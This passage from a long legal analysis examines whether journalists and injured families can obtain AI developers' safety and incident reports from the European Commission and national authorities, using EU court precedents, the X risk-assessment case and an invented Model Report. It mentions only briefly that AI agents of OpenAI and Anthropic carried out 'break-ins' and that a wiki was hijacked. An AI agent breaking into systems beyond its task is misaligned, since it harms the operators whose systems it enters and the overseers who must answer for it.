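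The closest precedents involve medicines. PTC Therapeutics and MSD had sent study reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to get drugs approved, PTC's for people and MSD's for animals. After approving the drugs, the agency decided to release the reports with some redactions. Another drug company had requested access in PTC's case, according to *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, published by the German think tank cep. PTC and MSD argued that every part of the reports was confidential, and both lost their cases in January 2020.

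The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises the rulings. An agency may rely on a general presumption that a category of documents is confidential, but it doesn't have to, and a company can't insist on it. A company that objects to release has to identify the harmful passages and explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in enough detail for a court to see how release would foreseeably harm its commercial interests. A vague warning that competitors might misuse the data isn't enough.

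The company must also explain this before the agency decides, because a court judges the decision on what the agency knew at the time. Witness statements that arrived after the decision made no difference. The court also rejected the companies' argument that a collection of published and unpublished data would give competitors a "roadmap" to a rival product, according to *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, a note by the law firm Allen & Overy.

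A developer that waits for the Commission's letter could have only a week to go through a long Model Report passage by passage. It would do better to prepare its objections when it submits the report. If it can justify secrecy for only some passages, the Commission must release the rest. An exception also applies only for as long as the content justifies it, so a description of a filter that the developer replaced years ago may no longer qualify.

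However, the EMA wanted to release the reports. The rulings prevent a company from making an agency keep a whole report secret, but they don't require a reluctant agency to release one. The AI Office depends on developers' cooperation and may be less willing than the EMA to release reports.

### How often the Commission refuses

The European Commission's *Report on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026) records 6,434 first applications and 697 confirmatory applications that year. At the first stage, the Commission refused 22.8% of the documents requested, released 48.7% in part and 28.5% in full. At the confirmatory stage, it upheld its first decision on 34.3% of documents, gave partial access to 46.3% and full access to 19.5%. So applicants who asked again gained more access to about two-thirds of the documents.

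| Ground | Share of exceptions applied, first stage | Share of exceptions applied, confirmatory stage |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 54.6% | 42.8% |
| Commercial interests | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| Investigations, inspections and audits | 8.0% | 21.5% |
| Public security | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Decision-making, pending or closed | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| Court proceedings and legal advice | 2.4% | 10.1% |

These are shares of all the exceptions the Commission applied, whether to a whole document or part of one, so they can't be used to work out what share of outright refusals rested on commercial interests or investigations. Personal data probably comes first because officials black out names in documents they otherwise release. Excluding personal data, commercial interests make up about 31% of exceptions at the first stage, and investigations about 18%. The share for investigations rises to about 38% at the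 confirmatory stage, perhaps because applicants are more likely to contest a withheld file than a missing name.

The figures cover every subject the Commission deals with. The department that includes the AI Office received 5.6% of the first applications, or about 360, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI safety reports. I would not use the 22.8% to estimate how likely the Commission is to refuse access to a safety report.

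### Requests for AI documents so far

There is no public record of anyone requesting a Model Report or a serious incident report under the AI Act. Someone may have requested one privately, since applicants don't have to publish their correspondence. The requests published on the website AsktheEU concern much less sensitive material.

One request was for a presentation the AI Office had given to members of the European Parliament on how the AI Act fits with other laws. Schmalenberger (2025, *AI Act presentation*) made the request in September, and the Commission released the presentation after extending its deadline once.

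In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale applied from a London address in January 2025 for responses to a public consultation on general-purpose AI. Officials replied that they no longer accepted requests from people who were neither EU citizens nor residents, but later processed the request anyway. Veale narrowed it to 15 documents, including one from developers of general-purpose models, and received 16 attachments. Veale complained that the Commission had left out files that respondents had attached to their answers, and that these files often contained the whole substance. The Commission missed its deadline for the confirmatory application, registered a new request and missed that deadline too. Confidentiality is unlikely to explain the delay, because the Commission had told respondents from the start that it might publish their answers.

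In an older case, a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission's trade department in April 2023 for documents about the proposed AI Act. By August it had received no answer, even to its confirmatory application, according to the European Ombudsman (2024). The Commission eventually identified 14 documents, refused two and withheld parts of two more, citing international relations. It granted wider access after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry.

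The closest case to a request for a Model Report is a request for a risk assessment by the social network X. The Commission refused to release the assessment. The Ombudsman found maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

### The invented report, line by line

Suppose a journalist asks for the fictional developer's Model Report, and an official examines each passage instead of relying on a general presumption. The likely results are:

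| Ground | (a) Self-harm in 3% of long conversations | (b) How the filter works | (c) Two staff members advised delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public security | No | Unlikely | No |
| Commercial interests | Arguable | Yes | Weak |
| Court proceedings and legal advice | No | No | Only if it was legal advice, and even then uncertain |
| Investigations | If release would harm one | If release would harm one | If release would harm one |
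| Decision-making | Only if a decision is pending | Only if a decision is pending | Only if a decision is pending |
| Personal data | No | No | Names and identifying details |

The developer's strongest case for withholding text is passage (b). It can explain what the filter does, what it cost to develop and how a competitor could copy it, the sort of detail that PTC failed to give. It could add that people would use the description to get around the filter. With a self-harm filter, that would endanger individual users but probably not public security. If the filter instead blocked requests for help with biological weapons, the Commission could rely on the public security exception, which no public interest in disclosure could override.

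Passage (a) is harder to protect. The developer would have to show how releasing the figure could damage its business, not just say that customers wouldn't like it. Even if it did, the journalist could argue that parents and users need to know about the risk. The developer might answer that publication isn't necessary because the AI Office can order it to fix the chatbot. That answer is weaker if people are already using the chatbot and the AI Office hasn't acted. I think the journalist would probably get (a), unless an investigation was under way.

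For passage (c), the official would remove the employees' names, and their job titles if those would identify them. The decision-making ground doesn't protect a debate inside the company, because it exists to protect the Commission's own decisions. The developer would mainly worry that the family's lawyers could use the passage to show that it had ignored a warning. In a 2011 case about a hydrogen peroxide cartel, the General Court held that a cartel member's interest in avoiding damages claims was not a commercial interest that deserved protection. The developer could reply, as with the Bank Austria ruling, that it has broken no law, but it would still need to name some commercial harm other than being sued.

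## Can the Commission refuse a safety report without examining it?

The line-by-line result for the invented Model Report depends on an official reading the report. For some kinds of document, EU courts let an institution skip that reading and rely on a general presumption that release would cause harm. The institution can then refuse access to all documents of that kind, including their harmless parts, unless the applicant shows otherwise. If a presumption covered Model Reports, the Commission could refuse to give the journalist the 3% figure along with everything else. No EU court seems to have decided whether a presumption covers them.

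### Where the presumptions come from

Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau, a German glassmaker, had received financial help from the German state, and the Commission was investigating whether that help was lawful. In March 2002 the company asked for access to everything in the Commission's files on its own cases and on state aid to a competitor, Schott Glas. The Commission refused, arguing that these investigations depend on "mutual confidence" between the Commission, the government and the companies, so that all of them can speak freely.

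The EU's lower court annulled most of the refusal in 2006 because it found this reason too general. The court also thought it paradoxical to cite free dialogue between the parties as a reason to withhold the papers from one of them.

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 29 June 2010* (2010) reversed that ruling. The Court reasoned that a state aid review is a procedure between the Commission and the government that gave the aid, and that nobody else has a right to consult the file. If others could get the file through an access request, they could read all the submissions and respond to them, which would change the nature of the procedure. The Commission may therefore presume that releasing any document in the file would undermine the investigation.

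So the Court based the presumption on who had a right to see the file, not on the argument about mutual confidence. It allowed applicants to rebut the presumption by showing either that it doesn't cover a particular document or that a higher public interest justifies release. The glassmaker had done neither, and cited only its own interest as the recipient of the aid.

In 2012 the Court recognised a similar presumption for merger files. Agrofert, a Czech company, had asked for documents about a takeover in the oil industry. According to Lenaerts in *Speaking Notes*, the ruling lets the Commission presume that release would harm both the companies' commercial interests and the merger investigation. Under the merger rules that the Court of Justice cited, people who obtain documents through access to the file may use them only in that merger case.

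Cooperation did play a part in the merger rulings. The Court said that companies might be less willing to cooperate in a pending case if they expected the Commission to publish their information after the case closed. The Court treated this as plausible without asking for evidence.

EU courts have since accepted presumptions for other files, including those of the EU's anti-fraud office. They generally look for these features:

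- The documents belong to one category, so the same objection applies to all of them.
- The rules of the procedure limit who can see the file.
- Public access would threaten the purpose of the procedure.

The Court of Justice has also refused to recognise a presumption. In 2018 ClientEarth won a case about impact assessments, the studies that the Commission carries out before it proposes a law. The Court held that institutions must apply presumptions strictly because they are exceptions to the normal duty to examine each document. But those studies were part of lawmaking, and the public has a stronger claim to see lawmaking documents than a company's report.

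### What cartel victims had to show

EnBW, a German energy company, wanted compensation from a cartel of companies that made switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electricity grids. The Commission had already taken action against the cartel in 2007. EnBW asked for all the documents in the Commission's file on the cartel, according to Lexgo's *The Court of Justice allows the Commission to rely on general presumptions* (2014), and the Commission refused.

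The General Court sided with EnBW in 2012, partly because it thought the presumption ended when the Commission's procedure did. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in February 2014 and held that the presumption applied to cartel files too.

The Court didn't rule out that a victim's claim for compensation could justify release. In the key paragraph, quoted in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Access to information as a procedural right of a cartel victim* (2014), the Court said that EnBW had claimed only to be "utterly dependent" on the documents. EnBW should have shown that they would give it the evidence it needed, which is hard to do without having read them, and that it had no other way to get that evidence.

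The Dutch government had failed with a similar request in 2013. It wanted the confidential version of the Commission's decision on a cartel in bitumen, which is used to build roads, and argued that taxpayers had paid the inflated prices. The General Court held that a claim for damages is a private interest even when a government brings it, according to Mondaq's *Don't bank on the Transparency Regulation to give you access*. The court left the national judge hearing the claim to decide what evidence was needed, and that judge could ask the Commission for documents.

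The family in the invented example would probably fail the EnBW test. It can ask a court to order the developer to produce the Model Report, so it would struggle to show that an access request is its only option. It would have a stronger case for access to the results of the AI Office's own tests if the developer has no copy of them, but it would still have to explain how those results would help its claim.

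### The Commission's list of December 2024

*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080*, which contains the access rules described earlier, lists 11 kinds of document that the European Commission presumes it would be harmful to release. One entry covers competition cases, foreign subsidy cases and several other procedures. These include procedures under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of large technology companies, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. The entry ends with "and comparable administrative procedures".

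The list doesn't name the AI Act, although the Act had been in force for four months when the Commission adopted the list. We can't infer much from the omission, because the list only gives examples and the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Proceedings under the AI Act look comparable to those under the DSA, because in both the Commission can demand information and impose fines, and only the parties can see the file.

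The wording is stricter than the case law in at least one respect. It allows access only if the applicant demonstrates an overriding public interest, while the case law also lets the applicant show that the presumption doesn't cover a particular document. Some entries apply only to "on-going" proceedings, which count as ongoing until the final decision can no longer be challenged in court. The entry on DSA and comparable procedures has no such limit.

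A presumption isn't legally valid just because the Commission puts it on a list. The General Court has held that an institution's internal rules must comply with the access law as the courts interpret it. The list is therefore better evidence of what the Commission will argue than of what it may lawfully refuse.

Two pending cases challenge the rules. Access Info, a group that campaigns for the right to information, sued in March 2025 with Emilio De Capitani and Päivi Leino-Sandberg. According to Access Info's *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission’s new access to documents rules* (2025), they argue that several provisions violate the access law, the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. ClientEarth asked the Commission to repeal the rules and sued after it refused. ClientEarth (2025) gives the examples of drafts, legal advice, environmental impact assessments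 and officials' messages, so its case may not test the entry on DSA procedures.

Neither case seems to have reached judgment by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation* (2026) lists no ruling in either for 2025. The General Court could also dismiss a challenge on procedural grounds, which would leave the lawfulness of the list undecided until someone contested an actual refusal.

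### The request for X's risk assessment

The closest precedent for a Model Report is the annual risk report that the DSA requires from the largest online platforms. In it, they assess how their services could cause serious harm, for example by spreading illegal content or endangering children. They send the report to the Commission and must publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit, although they may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security or users.

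The social network X sent in its first report in September 2023, and a journalist asked for it less than two weeks later. The main events, from the Ombudsman's account and the Commission's, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2023 | X sends the report to the Commission |
| 26 September 2023 | The journalist requests it |
| 8 November 2023 | The Commission refuses, citing X's commercial interests |
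| 9 November 2023 | The journalist asks the Commission to reconsider |
| 18 December 2023 | The Commission announces a formal investigation of X, based partly on the report |
| 20 June 2024 | The Commission refuses again, now relying on a general presumption |
| 19 September 2024 | The journalist complains to the European Ombudsman |
| 27 November 2024 | X publishes a redacted version on the last permitted day |
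| 3 November 2025 | The Ombudsman recommends that the Commission examine the report |
| 7 May 2026 | The Ombudsman closes the case with a finding of maladministration |

No formal investigation was open when the journalist first asked. The Commission's deadline for answering the second application, unless extended, fell around the end of November 2023, which was still before the investigation opened. The Commission took more than seven months to answer, and by June 2024 it could cite the investigation as a reason to refuse.

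#### The Commission's case for secrecy

The Commission compared DSA investigations to competition cases. In both, it can demand information, interview people, inspect premises and impose fines. The DSA also gives only the parties a right to see the file and binds officials to professional secrecy. In its reply to the recommendation, the Commission argued that companies can expect secrecy for information they supply "on an obligatory or voluntary basis", except for what it publishes in its decisions.

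X would have to publish a version of the report later anyway. The Commission argued that releasing the report before then would deprive X of the chance to remove confidential passages. If X didn't answer a consultation, officials would have to decide themselves which passages were dangerous to publish, and X might sue over their decision.

The Commission also argued that release would damage the trust between the Commission, the platforms and potential informants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. It said the platforms and informants would become reluctant to cooperate, which would make the law harder to enforce. This is close to the "mutual confidence" argument from the glassmaker's case more than twenty years earlier.

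According to the Ombudsman's summary, the Commission said in its June 2024 refusal that its DSA investigation was meant to ensure "contestable and fair markets" where "gatekeepers" operate. That is the purpose of the Digital Markets Act, not the DSA. The Commission may have reused its reasoning from another case, which is easier to do when nobody has to examine the document.

Finally, the Commission said there was no overriding public interest in release. It said that wanting to understand the risks of using a platform is a private interest, and that many private interests together don't make a public one.

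#### The Ombudsman's answer

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected the comparison with competition cases mainly because of the duty to publish. Courts had accepted presumptions for procedures whose rules were mostly designed to keep the file confidential. The DSA requires platforms to publish their risk assessments whether or not the Commission is investigating them. A platform therefore can't expect the whole report to stay secret, and it makes little sense to presume that every page is commercially sensitive.

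The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) also rejected the argument that X might not answer a consultation. Any outside author might fail to answer, so by that reasoning the Commission could never release a document that someone else wrote. Judging whether information is commercially sensitive is part of the Commission's job under the access law.

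Anjinho thought release was unlikely to destroy the trust on which the dialogue with platforms depends. Platforms must by law cooperate and supply relevant information, and the Commission can fine them if they don't. On the public interest, she pointed out that platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights. She also mentioned how quickly new AI tools are appearing, and said people need timely information about risks to decide whether a service is safe to use.

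None of this made the Commission release anything. The Ombudsman's findings don't bind it, and it had already rejected the recommendation to examine the report. The case closed more than two and a half years after the first request, with X's redactions still in place. The Commission said it had not contested them.

The journalist might have done better in court, where a judge could have annulled the refusal. But applicants normally have about two months to sue, and a complaint to the Ombudsman doesn't extend that period. The journalist complained three months after the second refusal, when it was probably too late to sue.

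The finding still carries some weight, because the Ombudsman doesn't routinely criticise the Commission. The Ombudsman closed 104 complaints about access to Commission documents in 2025 and, according to the Commission, made eight findings of maladministration, including this one. A court could agree with the Ombudsman's reasoning, but it wouldn't have to.

### Does the duty to publish have an equivalent for Model Reports?

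The AI Act has no equivalent. It doesn't require developers to publish a risk assessment, and signatories of the Code of Practice promise only the limited summaries described earlier.

| | Merger file | X's risk assessment | Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a right to see the file? | The companies involved | The parties to a DSA case | The accused developer, after preliminary findings |
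| Do officials have a duty of secrecy? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company publish the document? | No | Yes, with redactions | No, though signatories promise some summaries |
| Must the company supply it? | Yes | Yes | Signatories promise to |

A Model Report is closer to a merger file than to X's risk assessment because EU lawmakers did not require its publication. The Ombudsman's main argument therefore doesn't apply to it. The Commission could argue that the lawmakers left out this requirement deliberately, since they had included one in the DSA two years earlier.

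An applicant could reply that a published summary shows that parts of the report are harmless to disclose. If a developer has published its main findings, the Commission can't credibly presume that every sentence about them is secret. California law gives applicants a similar argument, because since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Both arguments help most with findings the developer has already published, and much less with the 3% figure, which it left out of its summary.

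The Commission has already tried to extend a presumption to another new law. An environmental campaigner asked for a mining company's application for special status under the Critical Raw Materials Act, a 2024 EU law meant to secure supplies of important minerals. The Commission compared the application to bids for public contracts, for which courts accept a presumption. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, from March 2026, didn't settle whether the comparison was right, because the Commission had also examined the documents. They contained detailed business plans throughout, and the Ombudsman found no maladministration.

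The AI Office could do the same with a Model Report by claiming a presumption and also explaining, passage by passage, why release would cause harm. That would protect its decision if a court later rejected the presumption. It would also give the applicant most of what the journalist in the X case wanted, an examination of the actual document.

### Is a legal duty to cooperate enough?

The Ombudsman's answer about trust depends on the company having no choice, which is only partly true of what developers tell the AI Office.

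It works well for answers to formal information requests, which the Commission can enforce with fines. It also works for serious incident reports, though less well where it is unclear whether the Act requires a report. If journalists could obtain early, voluntary warnings like those OpenAI and Anthropic gave about their agents' break-ins, a company could wait until it had to report, and the AI Office would learn of the next incident later.

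Model Reports fall in between. A developer sends one because it signed a voluntary code, and it could withdraw its signature. But the AI Office could then demand much of the same information, so withdrawing wouldn't guarantee more secrecy.

A duty to cooperate also doesn't ensure full candour. If the AI Office never asks about internal disagreement, the invented developer might leave out item (c), the two employees' advice to delay, without answering any question falsely. The threat of a fine does little to make a developer disclose doubts that the regulator doesn't know about.

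The Commission did not support its claim about trust with evidence that platforms had become less open after a release, though the Ombudsman also offered no evidence that they hadn't. The Commission's point about informants seems stronger in general, because a researcher or employee who volunteers information usually has no duty to do so. But it is a poor reason to withhold a Model Report, which the developer writes itself, and the Commission could protect any informant's material separately.

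### Before, during and after proceedings

The Commission's case for a presumption is weakest **before it opens proceedings**. An access request can't upset the balance between the parties then, because there are no parties yet. The Commission would have to rely mostly on professional secrecy. EU officials owe that duty in every field, so if it were enough by itself, a presumption would cover almost any sensitive document a company sends to the Commission.

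In the X case, the Commission answered that a risk assessment joins its case file on the platform as soon as it arrives. The journalist also pointed to two other requests that the Commission had refused under a presumption without having opened a formal investigation. If a court accepted that approach for the AI Act, the presumption would apply to a Model Report from the day the developer submitted it. The argument has some support, because the courts have accepted a presumption for the early stage of cases against national governments, before anything reaches a judge. But a government at that stage already faces a specific accusation, whereas most Model Reports arrive because a company is launching a model.

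If the Commission refused to release a safety report without examining it while proceedings were open, it would probably win a court challenge. The proceedings would have all the features that the courts look for, including limits on who can see the file and how they may use it, much as in a merger case. If the Commission opens investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, it will very likely treat their answers about the break-ins as documents it can refuse to release without examining them.

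An applicant could still argue that a Model Report covers far more than the investigation does. The Ombudsman made this point about X's reports, which cover many risks, only some of which were under investigation. For example, an investigation into how a developer secures its test environments isn't an obvious reason to withhold findings about self-harm.

The X case also shows that requesting a report before the Commission opens proceedings doesn't guarantee a decision under the rules that apply at that stage. The Commission decides on the facts at the time of its decision, so if it opens proceedings while a request is pending, it can rely on them to refuse. Suing as soon as the Commission misses its deadline to reply is expensive, but it may be the only way to get a ruling before the situation changes.

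**After proceedings end**, the documents don't automatically become available, as the EnBW case showed. In the bitumen case, the presumption against disclosure applied whether or not the cartel decision was final, according to Lexgo's *General Court confirms rebuttable presumption*. Both were competition cases, and a court might see less need to keep a safety test secret once the developer has withdrawn the model.

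A refused applicant can apply again if the facts or the law have changed enough that wider access might now be justified. The end of an investigation or a developer's decision to publish part of the report would be a good reason to try. The Commission generally publishes its decisions on confirmatory applications with the names removed, so its first refusal of a Model Report at that stage should show whether it considers the AI Act "comparable".

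## Do national records laws offer an easier way in?

A journalist who can't get a safety report from the Commission could ask a national authority that has a copy. Authorities in each EU country apply that country's access rules to the documents they hold, so two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same report.

### Why several authorities may have the same information

National authorities normally won't have Model Reports, but they may have incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happen. If the software runs on a general-purpose model, one failure can lead to two reports, held by two authorities under different records laws. A leak of personal data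 could add a third report, to a data protection authority.

If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information the AI Office holds about a model, it can also ask the Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents about high-risk systems. One of these bodies is Sweden's Equality Ombudsman (DO), whose files come under a different section of the Swedish secrecy act from the one proposed for the main AI authorities. So even within one country, the same document could be easier to get from one office than from another.

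Under Regulation 1049/2001, a national authority that receives a request for a document "originating" from an EU institution must consult that institution, unless it is clear whether the document should be released. The institution has no veto, but the authority's decision must not jeopardise the regulation's objectives. The authority can also refer the request to the institution. On its wording, this rule covers an AI Office memo or the AI Office's own test results, but not a developer's incident report, which originates from the developer even if the AI Office forwarded it.

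### Sweden's inquiry into the AI Act

In October 2025 a Swedish government inquiry proposed new secrecy rules for the authorities that apply the AI Act. Sweden particularly needs such rules because its constitution makes official documents public unless parliament has made a fairly detailed exception. Sweden's Ministry of Justice (2020) explains in *Public access to information and secrecy* that a document an authority has received is official even if unregistered. Applicants generally don't have to give a name or a reason. If a secrecy provision might apply, officials can ask who wants the document and why, and the applicant can answer or drop the request. Everyone has this right, so the American family that can't apply to the Commission could apply in Sweden.

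Developers have less control over the release of their documents in Sweden than at the EU level. Persson points out in *Transparency of the Swedish Competition Authority* that Swedish authorities have no duty to consult the company that wrote a document, and that the company can't appeal a decision to release it. A developer might therefore not learn of a request until a newspaper reports on it.

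In its comments to the government, the city of Gothenburg summarised the inquiry's proposals (Göteborgs Stad, 2026). One would extend a secrecy rule that other Swedish supervisors already use to investigations, permits and supervision under the AI Act. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Public access and secrecy* explains that, under this rule, information about a company's business or operations is secret if officials can expect its release to harm the company. Officials therefore need a reason to refuse disclosure.

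The inquiry would also require officials to release otherwise protected business information if the public had a strong enough interest in knowing about dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, dishonest trading or something similar. Decisions in market surveillance cases would not be secret under this rule.

The proposal for incident reports is stricter. Information in an Article 73 report would be secret unless it was clear that release would neither harm the company's future business nor defeat the purpose of the measures it had taken. Swedish lawyers call this a reverse harm test, because secrecy is the default. The secrecy could last for up to 40 years, and the proposed rule has no public-interest override. This is a little odd, because the public interest can justify releasing inspectors' findings that a system endangers people, but not a company's report of the same danger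 after someone has been hurt.

Two media organisations opposed this. *Remiss av betänkandet SOU 2025:101* (2026), from the Swedish Union of Journalists (Journalistförbundet), argued that officials in practice treat a reverse harm test as absolute secrecy. *Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), from the newspaper publishers' association (Tidningsutgivarna), reported the same experience. Both asked the government to make openness the default if it kept the rule at all.

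By contrast, *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), from the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), welcomed the rules. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, said companies need reliable protection for their trade secrets before they will cooperate with the authorities. None of these responses gave figures on how often officials release documents under a reverse harm test, or on how companies react when they do.

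#### What officials may tell a reporter

Swedish officials also have a constitutional right to give information to the media for publication. They can't hand over a secret document, but they can often describe its contents, unless parliament has ruled that out for that type of secrecy. An official who had read the invented Model Report might therefore be free to tell a reporter about the 3% figure, even if the registry had refused the reporter a copy. An AI Office official who did the same would breach professional secrecy.

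It isn't clear whether the new rules would restrict this right. In *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), the Chancellor of Justice (Justitiekanslern), a legal watchdog over public authorities, criticised the inquiry for not analysing the question. The answer also matters to developers, because a ban on releasing documents protects them less if people who have read the documents can talk about them.

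#### What applies in the meantime

The inquiry planned for its rules to take effect on 2 August 2026. In June, the government appointed five authorities to apply the AI Act, but only until the end of the year, according to Regeringen's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026). No bill on the secrecy proposals seems to have appeared by early December. The delay may not matter much for Article 73 reports, because the EU agreed in May to postpone the rules on high-risk systems.

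It could matter more for reports about general-purpose models, because the proposed incident rule covers reports under Article 73, not those that developers of these models file under Article 55. If the AI Office sent Sweden a copy of OpenAI's report on the hijacked wiki, Swedish officials would need another ground to keep it secret. They might find one in an existing provision on information received under EU law, which applies if release could be expected to impair Sweden's ability to take part in the cooperation concerned.

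If no provision applied, the Swedish constitution would require release while Article 78 of the AI Act required confidentiality. Persson describes this kind of conflict as unresolved. The EU holds that its law takes precedence, but Sweden made a special declaration about public access when it joined, and could argue that public access is part of its national identity. Persson expects that courts would interpret one law or the other to avoid a clash.

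### Germany and the Baumeister case

Germany's federal Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2006, also gives everyone a right to official information without having to show a personal stake in it. But a company can block the release of its business secrets by refusing consent, even if there is strong public interest in them. The authority usually has to give the company a month to comment, and can't release the information until the company has had time to challenge the decision.

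Authorities can also refuse if release could harm the supervisory work of financial, competition or regulatory authorities. This exemption fits the Federal Network Agency well, since the German government's choice for its main AI Act authority already regulates telecoms and energy networks. Another exemption covers information that a different law requires officials to keep secret, so a German official could cite Article 78 to refuse a request, which a Commission official can't do. Because of these exemptions, Germany needs a secrecy rule specific to AI much less than Sweden does.

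Ewald Baumeister's case tested how much of a financial supervisor's file is secret. Baumeister invested and lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German company that ran a Ponzi scheme and went into insolvency in 2005. He asked BaFin, the financial supervisor, for a special audit report, other auditors' reports, and BaFin's internal papers and correspondence about the company. An investor in his position would want to know what BaFin had been told and when.

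BaFin refused, and Baumeister sued. An appeal court in Kassel held that BaFin couldn't rely on a general notion of confidentiality but could protect specific business secrets, according to EU Law Radar, a legal blog. The Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice what counted as "confidential information" under the EU directive on investment firms, which binds supervisors to professional secrecy.

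The Court of Justice of the European Union's *All the information in the file of a financial supervision authority* (2018) summarises the answer. Not everything in the file is confidential. Information is confidential only if:

- it is not public; and
- its release would be likely to harm the interests of whoever supplied it or of third parties, or the proper functioning of the supervisory system.

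Officials must apply this test to the circumstances when they consider the request, not when they received the information. Business secrets generally lose their protection once they are five years old, unless the company shows that they remain essential to its commercial position or someone else's.

The five-year rule applies only to information that is confidential because of its commercial importance. Information kept confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy, can stay secret for longer.

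The directive only obliges supervisors to refuse confidential information. The Court left each country free to decide under its own law whether to give access to the rest or keep the whole file secret, so Baumeister didn't win a right to the file. The Court also left the German court to decide which of the requested documents met the test.

#### Would the same test apply to AI?

*Handle with Care* (2019), a commentary on the judgment, argues that it has implications beyond the financial sector. A court might well use the Baumeister test to decide what counts as "confidential business information" under Article 78. But the test can't be assumed to carry over automatically, since Smits and Badenhoop (2019), in *Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy for Financial Sector Supervisory Authorities*, wanted a single standard even within finance.

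If it did, the developer in the invented example could probably keep the 3% figure confidential at first, because the test refers to harm to the company's "interests", which is broad enough to include lost customers. After five years, the description of the self-harm filter would normally have lost its protection, since few AI companies would still depend on a filter that old. But most of the journalists and families who wanted the information would have needed it much sooner.

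A regulator could also argue that publishing safety reports would make developers less frank and so harm supervision. This argument falls under the last part of the test and isn't subject to the five-year rule, so it could outlast a claim based on trade secrets. The regulator would still have to show that the harm was likely, which is harder when the report is old and the model has been withdrawn.

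### When someone needs the file for a lawsuit

Baumeister's losses didn't affect the definition of confidential information, but three months later the Court of Justice took another applicant's possible lawsuit into account. Enzo Buccioni, a customer of an Italian bank in compulsory liquidation, had recovered only part of his money. He asked the Bank of Italy for documents to help him decide whether to sue it and the failed bank.

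The European Court of Justice (2018) accepted that financial supervisors may have to disclose information covered by professional secrecy for use in civil or commercial proceedings. Authorities and courts must weigh the applicant's interest in the information against the interest in secrecy, as Agence Europe also reported. The applicant, Buccioni, didn't have to sue first, but he had to identify the planned case and give precise and consistent reasons to think the documents were relevant to it. He could use them only for that case.

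This would suit the family in the invented example much better than Regulation 1049/2001, which takes no account of a personal need for a document. It would also suit the developer better, since newspapers and competitors would not also get the report.

But the Court was interpreting an exception in EU banking law. The directive allowed supervisors to disclose confidential information in civil or commercial proceedings if a bank had gone bankrupt or into compulsory liquidation. The AI Act has no such exception. The family could cite Buccioni to argue that professional secrecy has to allow some disclosure for lawsuits, but a court could answer that lawmakers would have written an exception into the Act if they had wanted one.

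Swedish courts have made a similar allowance in competition cases. Persson found that a company that had reported a suspected infringement got no special access if it had not said it would sue. When such a company declared that it intended to claim damages, the court required the competition authority to weigh the company's interest in the documents against secrecy. The court relied on EU case law about compensating cartel victims, so the allowance doesn't help people harmed by a chatbot either.

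Persson's cases also give a rough idea of how ordinary requests fare in Sweden. Of 18 appeal judgments on the competition authority's secrecy rules, 13 concerned information about companies, and the applicants won at least part of what they wanted in five. Many of these applicants were companies under investigation, which have stronger rights than the public. There are too few cases to predict much, but Swedish openness seems to have limits for business information.

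### The Netherlands and Ireland

The Dutch Open Government Act, in force since May 2022, lets anyone request information without giving a reason. Officials must withhold business and manufacturing data that a company gave the government in confidence, however strong the public interest in releasing it. They can withhold other competitively sensitive data, or information whose release would harm inspections and supervision, only if the interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in openness.

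Much therefore depends on what counts as business and manufacturing data. Dutch courts have traditionally limited the term to information that reveals how a company operates, makes its products, or deals with customers and suppliers. The description of the filter easily fits that definition. The 3% figure describes how the product behaves, so an applicant could argue that it falls outside the definition and that officials must weigh the public interest before withholding it. If information is more than five years old, officials who rely on a ground that involves weighing must explain why that ground still justifies secrecy. Baumeister uses the same five-year period, but the Dutch rule also covers the supervision ground.

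Ireland matters because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Its Freedom of Information Act 2014 protects trade secrets and other commercially sensitive information, but officials must release it if that would better serve the public interest. Another exemption covers information given in confidence if release would probably discourage similar people from giving such information in future, and if it is important that they keep giving it. The public interest can override this exemption too.

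Two other rules may prevent officials from applying these tests, which seem to favour journalists. The Irish Act requires refusal if EU law prohibits disclosure, so an authority could rely on Article 78, as in Germany. For some regulators, the Act also covers only administrative records. The Data Protection Commission is one of them, so a journalist could not use the Act to obtain a developer's report to it about a leak of chatbot conversations. Ireland has planned a national AI office, and the legislation that sets it up could exclude supervisory records in the same way.

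Sweden's system requires a separate provision for each kind of secret. Dutch and Irish officials can apply their general exemptions to AI Act files without waiting for parliament to legislate.

### Voluntary disclosures in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models, often before their release. It isn't a regulator and can't compel developers to provide anything. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so anyone in the world can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the department has to answer.

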